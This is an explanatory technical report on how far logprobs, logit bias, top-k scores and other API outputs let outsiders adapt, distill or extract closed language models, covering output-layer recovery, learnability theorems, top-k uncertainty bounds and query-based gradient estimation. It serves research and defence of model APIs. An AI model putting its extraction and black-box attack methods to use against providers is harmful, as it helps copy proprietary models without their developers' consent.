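# How far log-probabilities, embeddings and scores let outsiders adapt or copy closed AI models

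## What an API returns and what outsiders can do with it

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) secret. Customers reach it through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send a prompt and receive a response. The response is mostly text, but many APIs can also return numbers, such as how probable each word was, a vector that represents a passage, or a score for how good or how harmful an answer is. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* recommends accepting a classification only when the model's probability for it passes a threshold, and flagging the case for a human when the top two choices are close together. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* also treats the probabilities as a check on confidence.

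The same numbers also contain information about the model that produced them. How much that information helps an outsider, compared with text alone, depends on which numbers the API returns and what the outsider is trying to do.

### From an internal vector to a token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network condenses the text so far into an internal vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The model's last matrix, its output layer, turns that vector into one raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, write this step as ℓ = Wh, where h is the internal vector, W is the output layer and ℓ is the list of logits. The vocabulary is far longer than the vector. For example, the experiments in *Identified-Set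 Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with an internal vector of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If the vocabulary has just three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 2, the same logits give probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks A almost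 every time.

APIs that report these probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs, which here are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits. Softmax removes only information about any constant added to all the logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would have given the same probabilities. A complete list of logprobs is therefore nearly as informative as a complete list of logits.

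### The levels of access

When an API returns only text, the caller sees one draw from the distribution. If the token is A, the caller learns that A was possible and probably likely, but learns nothing about B or C. Repeating the request helps, but estimating C's probability of 0.09 with a standard error of one percentage point takes roughly 800 draws at that single position. The caller may not even see all the text, because providers often hide the reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer.

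Top-k logprobs are the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens; the API hides the rest. OpenAI's chat API reference page, *Create chat completion*, sets the maximum at 20 per position. Support varies between providers and models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned logprobs. If an API showed only A's logprob in the example, the caller would know that B and C shared the remaining 0.33 but not how it was split. In a real vocabulary, the remainder is spread over more than a hundred thousand tokens. Nie and colleagues found that an average of 17.6% of the probability stayed hidden when the top 20 tokens were visible on a Qwen model they had trained on mathematics problems.

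They also distinguish logprobs from raw logits. An API that returned the raw logits of the top k tokens would reveal less than one that returned their logprobs. Suppose the only tokens are A, B and C, and the caller sees logits of 2 for A and 1 for B but knows only that C's logit is no higher than 1. A's probability could then be anywhere between 0.58 and 0.73. A's logprob would give the exact probability, because the softmax total used to compute it includes C's logit.

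Full logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, would remove the ambiguity. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) analyse this case mainly as a preliminary step, since they knew of no production model that offered full logits. Finlayson and colleagues think providers probably withhold them because of their size, and possibly also for fear of abuse. With Qwen's vocabulary, a 500-token answer would come with about 76 million numbers, compared with 10,000 if the API returned only the top 20 for each token.

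Logit bias lets the caller add a chosen number to the logit of each selected token before the model samples the next token. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. The extremes should ban or force a token, while values near 1 only make it somewhat more likely. Adding 1 to B in the example makes the logits 2, 2 and 0 and the probabilities 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. A caller who can shift logits can also influence which tokens appear in a top-k list, which matters for secrecy. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat an API with both logit bias and top-k lists as a different case from one with logit bias alone.

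An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025) gives semantic search and content discovery as typical uses. An embedding API usually runs a model built for that purpose, so its embeddings don't expose the internals of the company's chat model.

Reward and classifier scores reduce a whole response to a few numbers. A reward model scores how good an answer is, and a moderation classifier estimates how likely it is to break a given policy. Each score reveals very little about the model that produced the answer, but it may measure exactly what the caller wants to improve. Scores are therefore hard to rank against logprobs, and the order here only roughly follows increasing access.

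People who audit AI systems use a coarser scale. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and studying outputs, white-box access as access to everything including the weights, and grey-box access as anything in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes logprobs, full logits, input embeddings, classifier responses and fine-tuning on custom data all as grey-box access, although these have very different consequences for copying a model.

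### Four meanings of fine-tuning from outside

Strictly speaking, fine-tuning means training a model further so that its weights change. For a closed model, only the provider can do that. Some providers sell it as a service. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists a supervised method (the customer supplies example answers), a preference method (pairs of better and worse answers) and a reinforcement method (a grader scores attempts). The provider runs the training and keeps the new weights. The customer doesn't need logprobs for this, and can't use them to fine-tune the model without the provider, because reading a model's outputs doesn't change its weights. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that privacy concerns deter some developers from sharing their data. OpenAI also closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026,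 and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

Optimising the input means searching for a better prompt without changing the model. Text output is enough if the outsider can judge the answers, but scores reveal smaller improvements. Suppose a new wording raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.15. The sampled answer will most likely be wrong both times, but the logprob of the right answer will rise from −2.30 to −1.90. From many such comparisons, an outsider can build a zeroth-order gradient estimate, which approximates the direction of improvement using only function values, without access to the model's internals. However, prompts consist of tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason why older extraction methods, which relied on tiny changes to numerical inputs, do not carry over to production language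 models.

Decode-time steering changes the next-token scores as the model writes. Outsiders must be able to intervene at each step, so an API that returns only finished text is not enough. Hiranandani and colleagues train a small model, multiply its probabilities by the closed model's at each step, and rescale the results to sum to 1. In the running example, if the small model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the combined probabilities are 0.45, 0.49 and 0.06, so B replaces A as the most likely token. The method needs the closed model's token probabilities both to train the small model and at every step of generation.

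In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learn one fixed list of biases from sampled answers, rewards and token probabilities, then apply it at every step through the ordinary logit-bias control. Because the list stays the same whatever the prompt, it is better suited to changing habits such as wordiness or formatting than anything that depends on context.

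The remaining meaning is training a separate copy, which requires the least from the API. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route, which is to collect large volumes of responses and fine-tune another model on them, as in the multi-account campaigns that Anthropic has reported. Logprobs can enrich the training data but are not required. Training a copy does not improve the closed model, but it makes the outsider independent of the provider. The copy keeps running even if the provider retires the model or closes the account, which would make a tuned prompt or a list of biases useless.

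Carlini and colleagues distinguish two goals in copying a model. Accuracy means matching the original's performance in some domain, while fidelity means giving nearly the same output as the original on every input, including its mistakes. A student model can have high accuracy but low fidelity.

### Distillation, and how to measure the gap

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and trained students on the teacher's probabilities as well as on correct answers. By their formula, at temperature 1, each training example pushes each of the student's logits by the target probability minus the student's own probability. Suppose an untrained student gives A, B and C one third each. If it is trained only on the fact that the teacher wrote A, the push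 is +0.67 on A and −0.33 on both B and C. If it is trained on the teacher's probabilities, the push is +0.33 on A, −0.09 on B and −0.24 on C, so the student also learns to rank B above C.

With enough samples of the next token from the same context, the average training update from text approaches the update from probabilities. In principle, text therefore trains the student model toward the same result, but with much more noise. In practice, long texts rarely repeat a context, so there are too few samples to average for each context separately.

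Hinton and colleagues showed how much a model's probabilities can convey beyond the correct labels. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller one made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised most 3s, and after they raised a single bias term it missed only 14 of 1,010. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities of 3 that the large network gave to other digits, which correct labels for those digits could not have taught it. However, the researchers chose the size of the bias adjustment to suit the test set, and the task involved only ten digits, whereas a language model may choose among a hundred thousand tokens.

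Two measures of the distance between teacher and student recur in this literature. The first, KL divergence, is the average extra surprise from predicting the teacher's tokens with the student's probabilities. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. For the know-nothing student the three terms are 0.460, −0.076 and −0.118, so the divergence is about 0.27. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and infinite if the student gives zero probability to a token that the teacher sometimes produces. Swapping the two models changes the result, here to 0.31.

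Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.33 + 0.09 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.33. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any event. Here that event is "the next token is A", which has probability 0.67 under the teacher and 0.33 under the student.

Neither number measures skill, so Nie and colleagues also compute capability recovery, which they call "private value recovery". This is the share of the teacher's advantage over the base model that the student gains. Their teacher solved 44.6% of a set of school mathematics problems and the base model solved 4.0%, so a student that solved 24.3% would have recovered half of that advantage.

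### From prediction APIs to language models

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. Hinton and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version that matched logits directly. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested whether outsiders could copy a model through its API, using target models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML. Those services returned precise confidence values with every prediction. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, each value gives one equation in the unknown weights, so about d + 1 queries are enough to recover a model with d inputs. They reproduced a digit classifier on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. When they used class labels alone, their copies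 of various model types still matched on more than 99% of inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. This was an early measurement of how much confidence values help with copying, though only for models small enough to recover by solving equations.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes early work in which researchers cloned services built on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, using only query access. Commercial text-generation APIs spread in the 2020s, and many offered logprobs and logit bias. In 2024, Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. concurrently showed that these options exposed facts about production models that their makers had kept secret. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that smaller models can gain reasoning ability from written reasoning traces, without logits.

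## Mathematical limits on what scores reveal

### The softmax bottleneck

For every prompt, the same output layer turns a short internal vector into a much longer list of logits, so the logits can't all vary independently.

A toy model shows how this works. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the internal vector has just two numbers, x and y. The output layer has one row for each token, and a token's logit is its row multiplied by the internal vector. If the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the four logits are x, y, −x and −y. Three prompts might give these results:

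| Prompt | Internal vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Second | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Third | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

The third list of logits is exactly twice the first minus the second, because the internal vectors have the same relation and multiplying by the output layer preserves it. Among any three vectors of two numbers, at least one is a weighted sum of the other two, so any three lists of logits from this model are linearly dependent. Each list has four numbers, so all the lists lie in a single plane within a four-dimensional space.

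If the internal vector has d numbers, a table of logits has rank at most d, however many prompts it covers. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a table of logprobs can have a rank one higher, because each list of logprobs is the list of logits minus a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. Subtracting each list's average from its entries removes the constant.

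The restriction also shows up in the probabilities. In the toy model, A's probability times C's equals B's times D's for every prompt. For the first prompt, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are about 0.696, 0.256, 0.013 and 0.035, and both products are about 0.009.

Yang and colleagues named this the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), a paper about the quality of language models rather than their secrecy. They proved that if the rank of the true table of log-probabilities exceeds d by more than one, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. They also conjectured that natural language has a high rank, which would make this a real handicap. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes a way to check how much the bottleneck matters in practice by finding the best rank-d approximation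 to observed next-token frequencies, with no other constraint. The remaining error is an upper limit on the distortion that the bottleneck causes.

### What the bottleneck reveals about each layer

An outsider can use the bottleneck because the plane is set by the output layer. In the toy model, two independent lists of logits identify the plane, and further lists add no new direction. With a real model, an outsider can collect lists until new ones stop adding directions. The number of lists needed to reach that point equals the length of the internal vector, a number many companies keep secret.

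The plane also determines the output layer, up to a change of coordinates. If the developer doubled every number in the toy model's output layer and halved x and y, the logits would stay the same, so an outsider couldn't distinguish the two versions from any set of replies. Researchers have recovered this kind of information from commercial models, although production APIs don't return full logits.

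The plane gives no direct information about the earlier layers. Those layers affect the logits only through the internal vector, and any network that produces two numbers could feed the toy model's output layer. A good model and a useless one would have the same plane if they shared the same output layer. An outsider who knows the plane can recover the internal vector for a prompt from its full list of logits, though in unknown coordinates. That vector is only the earlier layers' output, and working back from it to their weights is a separate and much harder problem.

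The output layer is also a modest part of most models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the small open model from the previous section, it has 1,024 × 151,936 numbers, or about 156 million, which is about a quarter of the model's size. The share is usually far smaller in large models, because the output layer grows in proportion to d while each earlier layer grows roughly with the square of d.

Theorists can recover the weights of inner components only in much simpler settings. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. It considers a single attention function that has one matrix and one vector as its parameters and returns one number per query. About d² queries, where d is the length of each input vector, are enough to estimate the parameters in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed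 power of the problem's size), even if the answers are slightly inexact. However, the learner submits numerical vectors of its choice directly to the function, whereas the caller of a commercial model submits tokens, and dozens of layers lie between the input and the output.

### Low logit rank

The softmax bottleneck applies to one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) asked whether a similar limit holds for longer stretches of text.

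If someone adds the word "because" to the end of each of the three prompts in the table, the network computes three new internal vectors. The new logits still lie in the plane, so they are still linearly dependent, but the weights could be quite different from 2 and −1. If the same weights worked for every possible continuation, the third prompt would be equivalent, in terms of logits, to a fixed mixture of the first two.

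To measure this, Golowich and colleagues built the extended logit matrix. Each row is a history (the text so far), and each column pairs a future (text added after the history) with a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the history and the future, minus the average logit at that position. A model has logit rank d if this matrix has rank at most d for every choice of histories and futures.

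The softmax bottleneck does not explain low rank in the larger matrix. It limits the rank for each future separately, to the length of the internal vector, and these limits add up. With 10,000 histories and an internal vector of 2,000 numbers, five futures are enough to bring the combined limit to 10,000, which the rank cannot exceed anyway because there are only 10,000 histories. Any low rank in the larger matrix must therefore come from what the model has learned.

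The measurements covered open models from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families, with one to seven billion parameters, and texts ranging from Wikipedia to computer code. The largest matrices had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. Storing a logit for every token would have required about ten trillion entries, so the researchers kept 50 tokens per future, usually the most likely ones.

They then looked at the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each successive independent direction contributes to it. In OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i to the power −0.536. If the values fall faster than i to the power −0.5, a fixed rank is enough for any given relative error, however large the matrix grows, but if they fall more slowly, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix. In most trained models, they fell slightly faster than this threshold.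 In an untrained OLMo model, the exponent was about −0.374, so the structure appears during training.

The pattern stayed much the same as the matrices grew, which is good evidence that it is real. But with an exponent of 0.536, the researchers' bound on the relative error shrinks only as the rank to the power −0.036, so halving the bound would take a rank more than 200 million times higher. "Approximately low rank" therefore fairly describes the trend, but it doesn't mean that a small table can reproduce the model closely.

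Golowich and colleagues tested how well the relations hold during text generation. They approximated the logits for a passage by a weighted sum of the logits for unrelated text, and used the same weights at every later step. Over 15 tokens, the total KL divergence from the real model, OLMo-1b, was 4.95, compared with 14.41 when they fitted the weights using only the immediate next token. The relations between histories therefore carry over to later tokens, but with considerable error, and finding the weights required the model's logits for the original passage.

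Golowich and colleagues also proved that a model has exact logit rank d if and only if a simple machine that stores d numbers can generate its text. At each step, the machine computes the logits as a linear function of those numbers, picks a token, and then multiplies the numbers by a matrix that depends on the token and the position. The machine is much simpler than a transformer (the usual design of language models) and easier to analyse, but it isn't compact. With a rank of 500, a vocabulary of 100,000 and texts of only 20 tokens, the matrices would contain about 500 billion numbers.

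### What is provably learnable

Even if an outsider knows that a model has low logit rank, text samples alone may not be enough to copy it. Suppose a model writes 300 random bits and then one more bit, which shows whether a secret subset of the 300 contains an odd number of ones. The last bit is wrong one time in ten. Finding the subset from random samples is the "noisy parity" problem, which computer scientists widely believe is infeasible to solve. Golowich and colleagues showed that a model of logit rank 2 can generate such sequences.

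A caller who can choose the first 300 bits has a much easier task. Changing a bit in the subset moves the probability of a final 1 between 0.9 and 0.1, while changing any other bit has no effect, so about 300 queries reveal the whole subset. Logits make this easier, but a few dozen sampled answers to each chosen prompt would show the same jump. The method depends on being able to choose prompts, which many text-only APIs also allow.

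The general learning theorems do rely on logits. *Sequences of Logits* proves that a learner can approximate any model whose logit rank is exactly d. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in d, the vocabulary size, the text length and the inverse of the permitted error. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended the result in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* to models whose logit rank is only approximately low, as in real models.

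The second theorem assumes that a matrix of rank d matches the model's logits to within a small average error, where the average is over histories and futures drawn mostly from the model's own text. In each query, the learner submits any sequence of tokens and receives all the next-token logits (or a close approximation). It can choose later queries based on earlier replies. The learner then produces a program that generates text by itself and whose distribution over whole texts is close to the original model's in total variation distance.

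The proof depends on a limit to the number of corrections the learner must make. The learner describes each history as a mixture of a few reference histories and checks the description against the model's logits on a set of futures. When a new future exposes an error, the learner adds it to the set. In a space of d dimensions, only about d futures can expose an error in a new direction, so the number of corrections stays manageable.

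Samples can't easily replace logits in this procedure, because mixing histories means adding and subtracting their logits, including those of tokens that almost never appear. A token with a logprob of −20 appears about once in 485 million draws, but its logit may matter a lot after the subtraction. As Golowich and colleagues note, an earlier algorithm by Liu and Moitra worked with sampled next tokens. It assumed that the table of probabilities, rather than logits, has low rank. Real language models are far from meeting this assumption, because different histories lead to almost entirely different continuations, so the rows of the probability table hardly overlap.

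The theorem is far from a practical method of copying commercial models, partly because its guarantee holds only if the approximation error falls as 1/d raised to a large enough power, where d is the rank. In OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens each, the error fell roughly as 1/d to the power 0.1. At that rate, a tenfold increase in rank reduces the error by only about a fifth, and halving the error takes a rank about a thousand times higher. Golowich and colleagues write that their assumptions match the measurements up to this exponent, but the theorem applies only if the exponent is large enough.

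The number of queries is another obstacle. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the proven upper bound is T¹³d⁴V/ε⁴, where T is the length of the text in tokens, d is the rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and ε is the permitted total variation distance. With 20 tokens, a rank of 500, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a permitted distance of 0.1, the bound is about 5 × 10³⁶ queries. Doubling the length of the text multiplies it by 8,192. The algorithm could need far fewer queries than this, but the fact that it runs in polynomial time doesn't make it practical.

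The guarantee also covers only typical text. If the distance is 0.1, the copy could be entirely wrong on any group of texts that together make up less than a tenth of what the model writes. That group might well include difficult mathematics or specialised code, which may be exactly what someone copying the model wants.

Finally, the theorem relies on an unusual form of access. Golowich and colleagues say that many APIs support queries of this kind, but Nie and colleagues object that the theorem uses the whole list of logprobs, while most production endpoints return only the top few.

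Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a tiny open model that writes children's stories, and obtained a model of rank 4,000. One of the new model's stories begins with a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". The writing is mostly grammatical but doesn't always make sense. The method therefore captures some of the original's behaviour, but this is no evidence that it would work on a model thousands of times larger.

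### What a top-k reply leaves open

When the API returns only the k highest scores, Nie and colleagues measure how much a single reply reveals about the rest. They compute the largest total variation distance between any two probability distributions that would have produced the same visible scores. This distance is the caller's worst-case uncertainty.

The harder case is an API that returns raw logits for the top k tokens, or logprobs shifted by an unknown constant, which leaves the hidden tokens' total probability open. At one extreme, their probabilities are practically zero. At the other, every hidden token is as likely as the k-th. Nie and colleagues prove that the distance between these two extremes is the largest possible, and that it equals

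U = (V − k)e^τ / (Z + (V − k)e^τ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest visible logit and Z is the sum of e raised to each visible logit. The previous section had a vocabulary of three tokens with visible logits of 2 and 1. Z is then 10.11 and e^τ is 2.72, so U is 2.72 / 12.83, or 0.21. A caller who knows the size of the vocabulary can compute U from a single reply.

If the API returns normalised logprobs, the caller can calculate the hidden tail mass (1 minus the sum of the visible probabilities) but not how it is divided among the hidden tokens. The largest distance between two distributions compatible with the visible probabilities is then normally equal to the hidden mass, though it can be smaller if very few tokens are hidden. If only one token is hidden, its probability is the whole hidden mass.

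Suppose the top five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.18, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, which leaves 0.07 for the hidden tokens. No hidden token can exceed 0.02, so at least four must share the 0.07. The same top five probabilities would appear whether the 0.07 belonged to four tokens with 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, to four completely different tokens with those probabilities, or in tiny amounts to all the hidden tokens. The total variation distance between the first two distributions is exactly 0.07.

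If the same reply had come as unnormalised scores, the caller would know only the ratios between the returned tokens' probabilities, such as the first token being 30 times as likely as the fifth. With Qwen's vocabulary, more than 150,000 hidden tokens could each be as likely as the fifth, which would make U 0.9997. The first token's probability could therefore be anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.645.

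A small hidden mass can still matter, depending on how the error is measured. If the caller with normalised logprobs guessed that the 0.07 was spread evenly over all the hidden tokens, but only four of them held it, the total variation distance would be just under 0.07. The KL divergence would be about 0.74, because it heavily penalises a guess that gives almost no probability to tokens that do occur.

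Nie and colleagues computed both kinds of uncertainty for 3,200 positions, using the Qwen model they had trained on mathematics. With the top 20 scores visible, U averaged 0.908 and the hidden tail mass averaged 0.176. U is higher because it is calculated as if each of the more than 150,000 hidden tokens were as likely as the 20th, whereas their actual probabilities keep falling. U would drop to 0.5 only if the 20th token held about 1/150,000 of the visible probability.

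For the same reason, showing more scores reduces U only slowly, from an average of 0.984 with five visible scores to 0.809 with a hundred. The figure of 0.908 applies to an API that hides the normalisation. For APIs that return ordinary top-20 logprobs, the relevant figure for the share of information hidden is 0.176.

Nie and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the KL divergence for unnormalised scores. The caller must choose how much probability to assign to the hidden tokens without knowing whether they have almost none of it or nearly all. When U is 0.908, the best compromise is to assign them about 0.42, which gives a divergence of about 0.54 at either extreme. No method based on that reply alone can guarantee a lower divergence.

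A caller who has the base model from which the developer trained the closed one can narrow the range of possible hidden scores. If the caller assumes that training raised no hidden logit by more than a certain amount, the hidden scores have lower ceilings. With a limit of 1, the average uncertainty fell from 0.908 to 0.492, and with a limit of 5 it fell to 0.752. However, even the limit of 5 was wrong at 21% of positions, because the mathematics training had raised some logits by more than that. The caller couldn't have discovered this from the visible scores.

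### Why the most likely tokens are nearly free

The softmax bottleneck does little to fill the gap. It ties the hidden logits to the visible ones, but it only weakly constrains the few most likely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* includes a proof that an internal vector of just two numbers can represent the most likely token and its probability as precisely as one likes. In the toy model, for example, if y is 0 and x grows, A's probability rises smoothly from 0.25 towards 1, and the other three tokens can take the lead in the same way.

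The toy model has more trouble making two tokens likely. A and C can't both have a probability of 0.45, because B's probability times D's would then have to be about 0.2, and those two probabilities can add up to only 0.10. A longer internal vector removes most such conflicts. With 1,024 numbers in the vector, the output layer can normally give any 20 chosen tokens any 20 logits, since there are far more adjustable numbers than conditions. The difficulty is keeping the other 150,000 or so logits low at the same time.

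Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, proved bounds showing that even a randomly initialised output layer can specify the probabilities of fairly large numbers of top tokens. Their experiments on random and trained matrices support the bounds. They also derived an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained output layer can specify.

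Having a shorter internal vector than its teacher doesn't by itself prevent a student model from matching the teacher's most likely tokens, which largely determine what the teacher writes. If almost any combination of top-20 probabilities is possible, a single top-20 reply contains almost no information about the particular output layer that produced it. The dependence that identifies the output layer appears only across many tokens and many replies.

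### Queries and text outside the theorems

The theorem of Nie and colleagues covers one reply at one position, and many callers can do more than it assumes. They prove that if a caller fixes a set of prompts in advance and the replies are independent, the average uncertainty over the set is the average of the separate uncertainties. In that case, adding prompts does not reduce the uncertainty for any one of them. But a real model's replies are not independent, because the same weights produce all of them.

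In the toy model, a caller who knew the output layer and saw only that the first prompt gave A a logit of 2 and B a logit of 1 could work out that the other logits are −2 and −1. The formula for U ignores the output layer, so it would still give an uncertainty of 0.35. A real internal vector has far more unknowns than 20 scores can determine, so one reply wouldn't be enough. Nie and colleagues accept that adaptive queries, in which the caller chooses each prompt after seeing earlier replies, might use such links between logits to do better than their limit, though how much better is unknown. Their theorem doesn't cover logit bias either, and rounded scores or a changed temperature would alter the calculation.

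Golowich and colleagues allow adaptive queries and arbitrary prompts, but they assume full logits. Neither theorem therefore covers a caller who sends many adaptive queries to an API that returns 20 logprobs, which is closer to real use than the setting of either theorem.

The top-k theorem's largest omission is generated text. Even at a single position, sampling can reveal tokens that the top-k list hides. In the example with 0.07 missing, about 70 of every 1,000 tokens drawn at temperature 1 would come from outside the top five, and the caller would see which tokens they were. A full answer also contains the model's choices at hundreds of successive positions, each of which depends on the ones before. A caller who receives scores for one token, picks a token, adds it to the prompt and asks again gets the same kind of sequence, so Nie and colleagues treat this as equivalent to generation.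 The theorem's limit on what one list of scores reveals therefore doesn't apply to what a student model can learn from whole answers. In Nie and colleagues' own distillation experiments, students learned more of the teacher's skill at mathematics from answers than from full logits.

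## Experiments on estimating gradients from scores

Scores can also help an outsider get better answers from a model without copying it. The outsider changes the input slightly, checks whether the score rises or falls, and uses the difference to decide what to change next.

### The two-point estimate

A developer who trains a network can calculate the gradient, which lists how quickly the score changes with each adjustable number. The usual method, backpropagation, works backwards through the network's layers and therefore requires the weights. A zeroth-order estimate needs only the score at a few chosen points. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, give the standard two-point version:

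g = z × [f(x + εz) − f(x − εz)] / 2ε

Here x is the list of adjustable numbers, f(x) is the score, z is a list of random numbers that sets a direction, and ε is a small step size. The fraction is the slope of the score along z. Multiplying it by z gives a list as long as x, which the outsider can use in place of the gradient.

Suppose x has two numbers, a and b, and the score is −(a − 3)² − (b − 1)². The score is highest at a = 3 and b = 1, but the outsider sees only scores, not the formula. At the starting point (0, 0), the true gradient is (6, 2). If z is (1, −1) and ε is 0.1, the two scores are −9.62 and −10.42. The slope is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the estimate is (4, −4), which has the right sign for a but the wrong sign for b. If z is (1, 1), the scores are −9.22 and −10.82 and the estimate is (8, 8). The two estimates take four queries in total, and their average is (6, 2), the exact gradient.

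The average is exact here because the two directions are perpendicular and there are only two dimensions. With random directions, the average gets closer to the gradient as the number of pairs grows.

### Why the cost grows with the number of dimensions

Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction. The cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradient shows how useful the measurement is. A cosine of 1 or −1 means they lie along the same line, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between the gradient and any d mutually perpendicular directions add to 1. A random direction therefore has an average squared cosine of 1/d and a root-mean-square cosine of 1/√d.

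The typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is 0.71 in two dimensions but about 0.045 in 500, an angle of more than 87 degrees. The estimate still points slightly uphill, because a negative slope reverses it, but nearly all of the movement is perpendicular to the gradient. Averaging over 500 random directions would raise the cosine to about 0.71, but this would take 1,000 queries and the estimate would still be about 45 degrees off.

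Malladi and colleagues cite classical results that suggest a slowdown in proportion to the number of dimensions. This linear figure is the better guide here, because a gradient estimate looks only for local improvements. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) describes the slowdown as exponential, which would be right for a search through every combination, since ten settings for each of 500 numbers make 10⁵⁰⁰ possibilities.

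### Why a score carries more information than a label

If an API returns only its most likely answer, a two-point estimate may find no slope even when a prompt has improved. Suppose a small change to a prompt raises the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.62 on every question in a set of yes-or-no questions. The answers stay the same, so accuracy does too, and the difference between the two function values is zero. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between wrong and right, which small changes to a prompt rarely cause. Logprobs can reveal the improvement because they show the change in probability.

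If the API samples its answers instead, the improvement changes how often each answer appears. But the outsider would need about 4,800 answers from each version of the prompt before the expected gap was twice its standard error.

### Origins in image classifiers

Researchers tested these methods on image classifiers before applying them to language models. An image is already a list of numbers that can change by tiny amounts. The researchers were looking for adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, yet the classifier gets them wrong.

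*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimated the slope for one input number at a time. Its largest target, the Inception-v3 network, takes images of 268,203 numbers, so one full gradient estimate would take 536,406 evaluations, two per number. The attack therefore searched over a coarse pattern of 3,072 numbers, enlarged it to the size of the image, and updated only 128 numbers in each round. In 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 evaluations, it changed the classification of 88.9% of 150 images. A method with full access to the network succeeded every time, with about a third of the distortion.

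Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used random directions that changed the whole image at once. They also set themselves a harder task, which was to make the same network choose a particular wrong category out of 1,000. They measured the cost at three levels of access:

| What the classifier returned | Median queries | Success rate |
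|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all categories | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| The top category and its probability | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| The top category only | 2.7 million | 90% |

Hiding all but one of the probabilities made the search take about four times as many queries. Hiding the last one multiplied the number of queries by another 54, but didn't prevent the attack. When they had only labels, Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score by adding random noise to the image and checking how often the label stayed the same, which takes many queries for each value. They used a different algorithm at each level, so the ratios partly reflect how good each algorithm was. Still, this is the clearest measurement of how much scores help in this kind of search.

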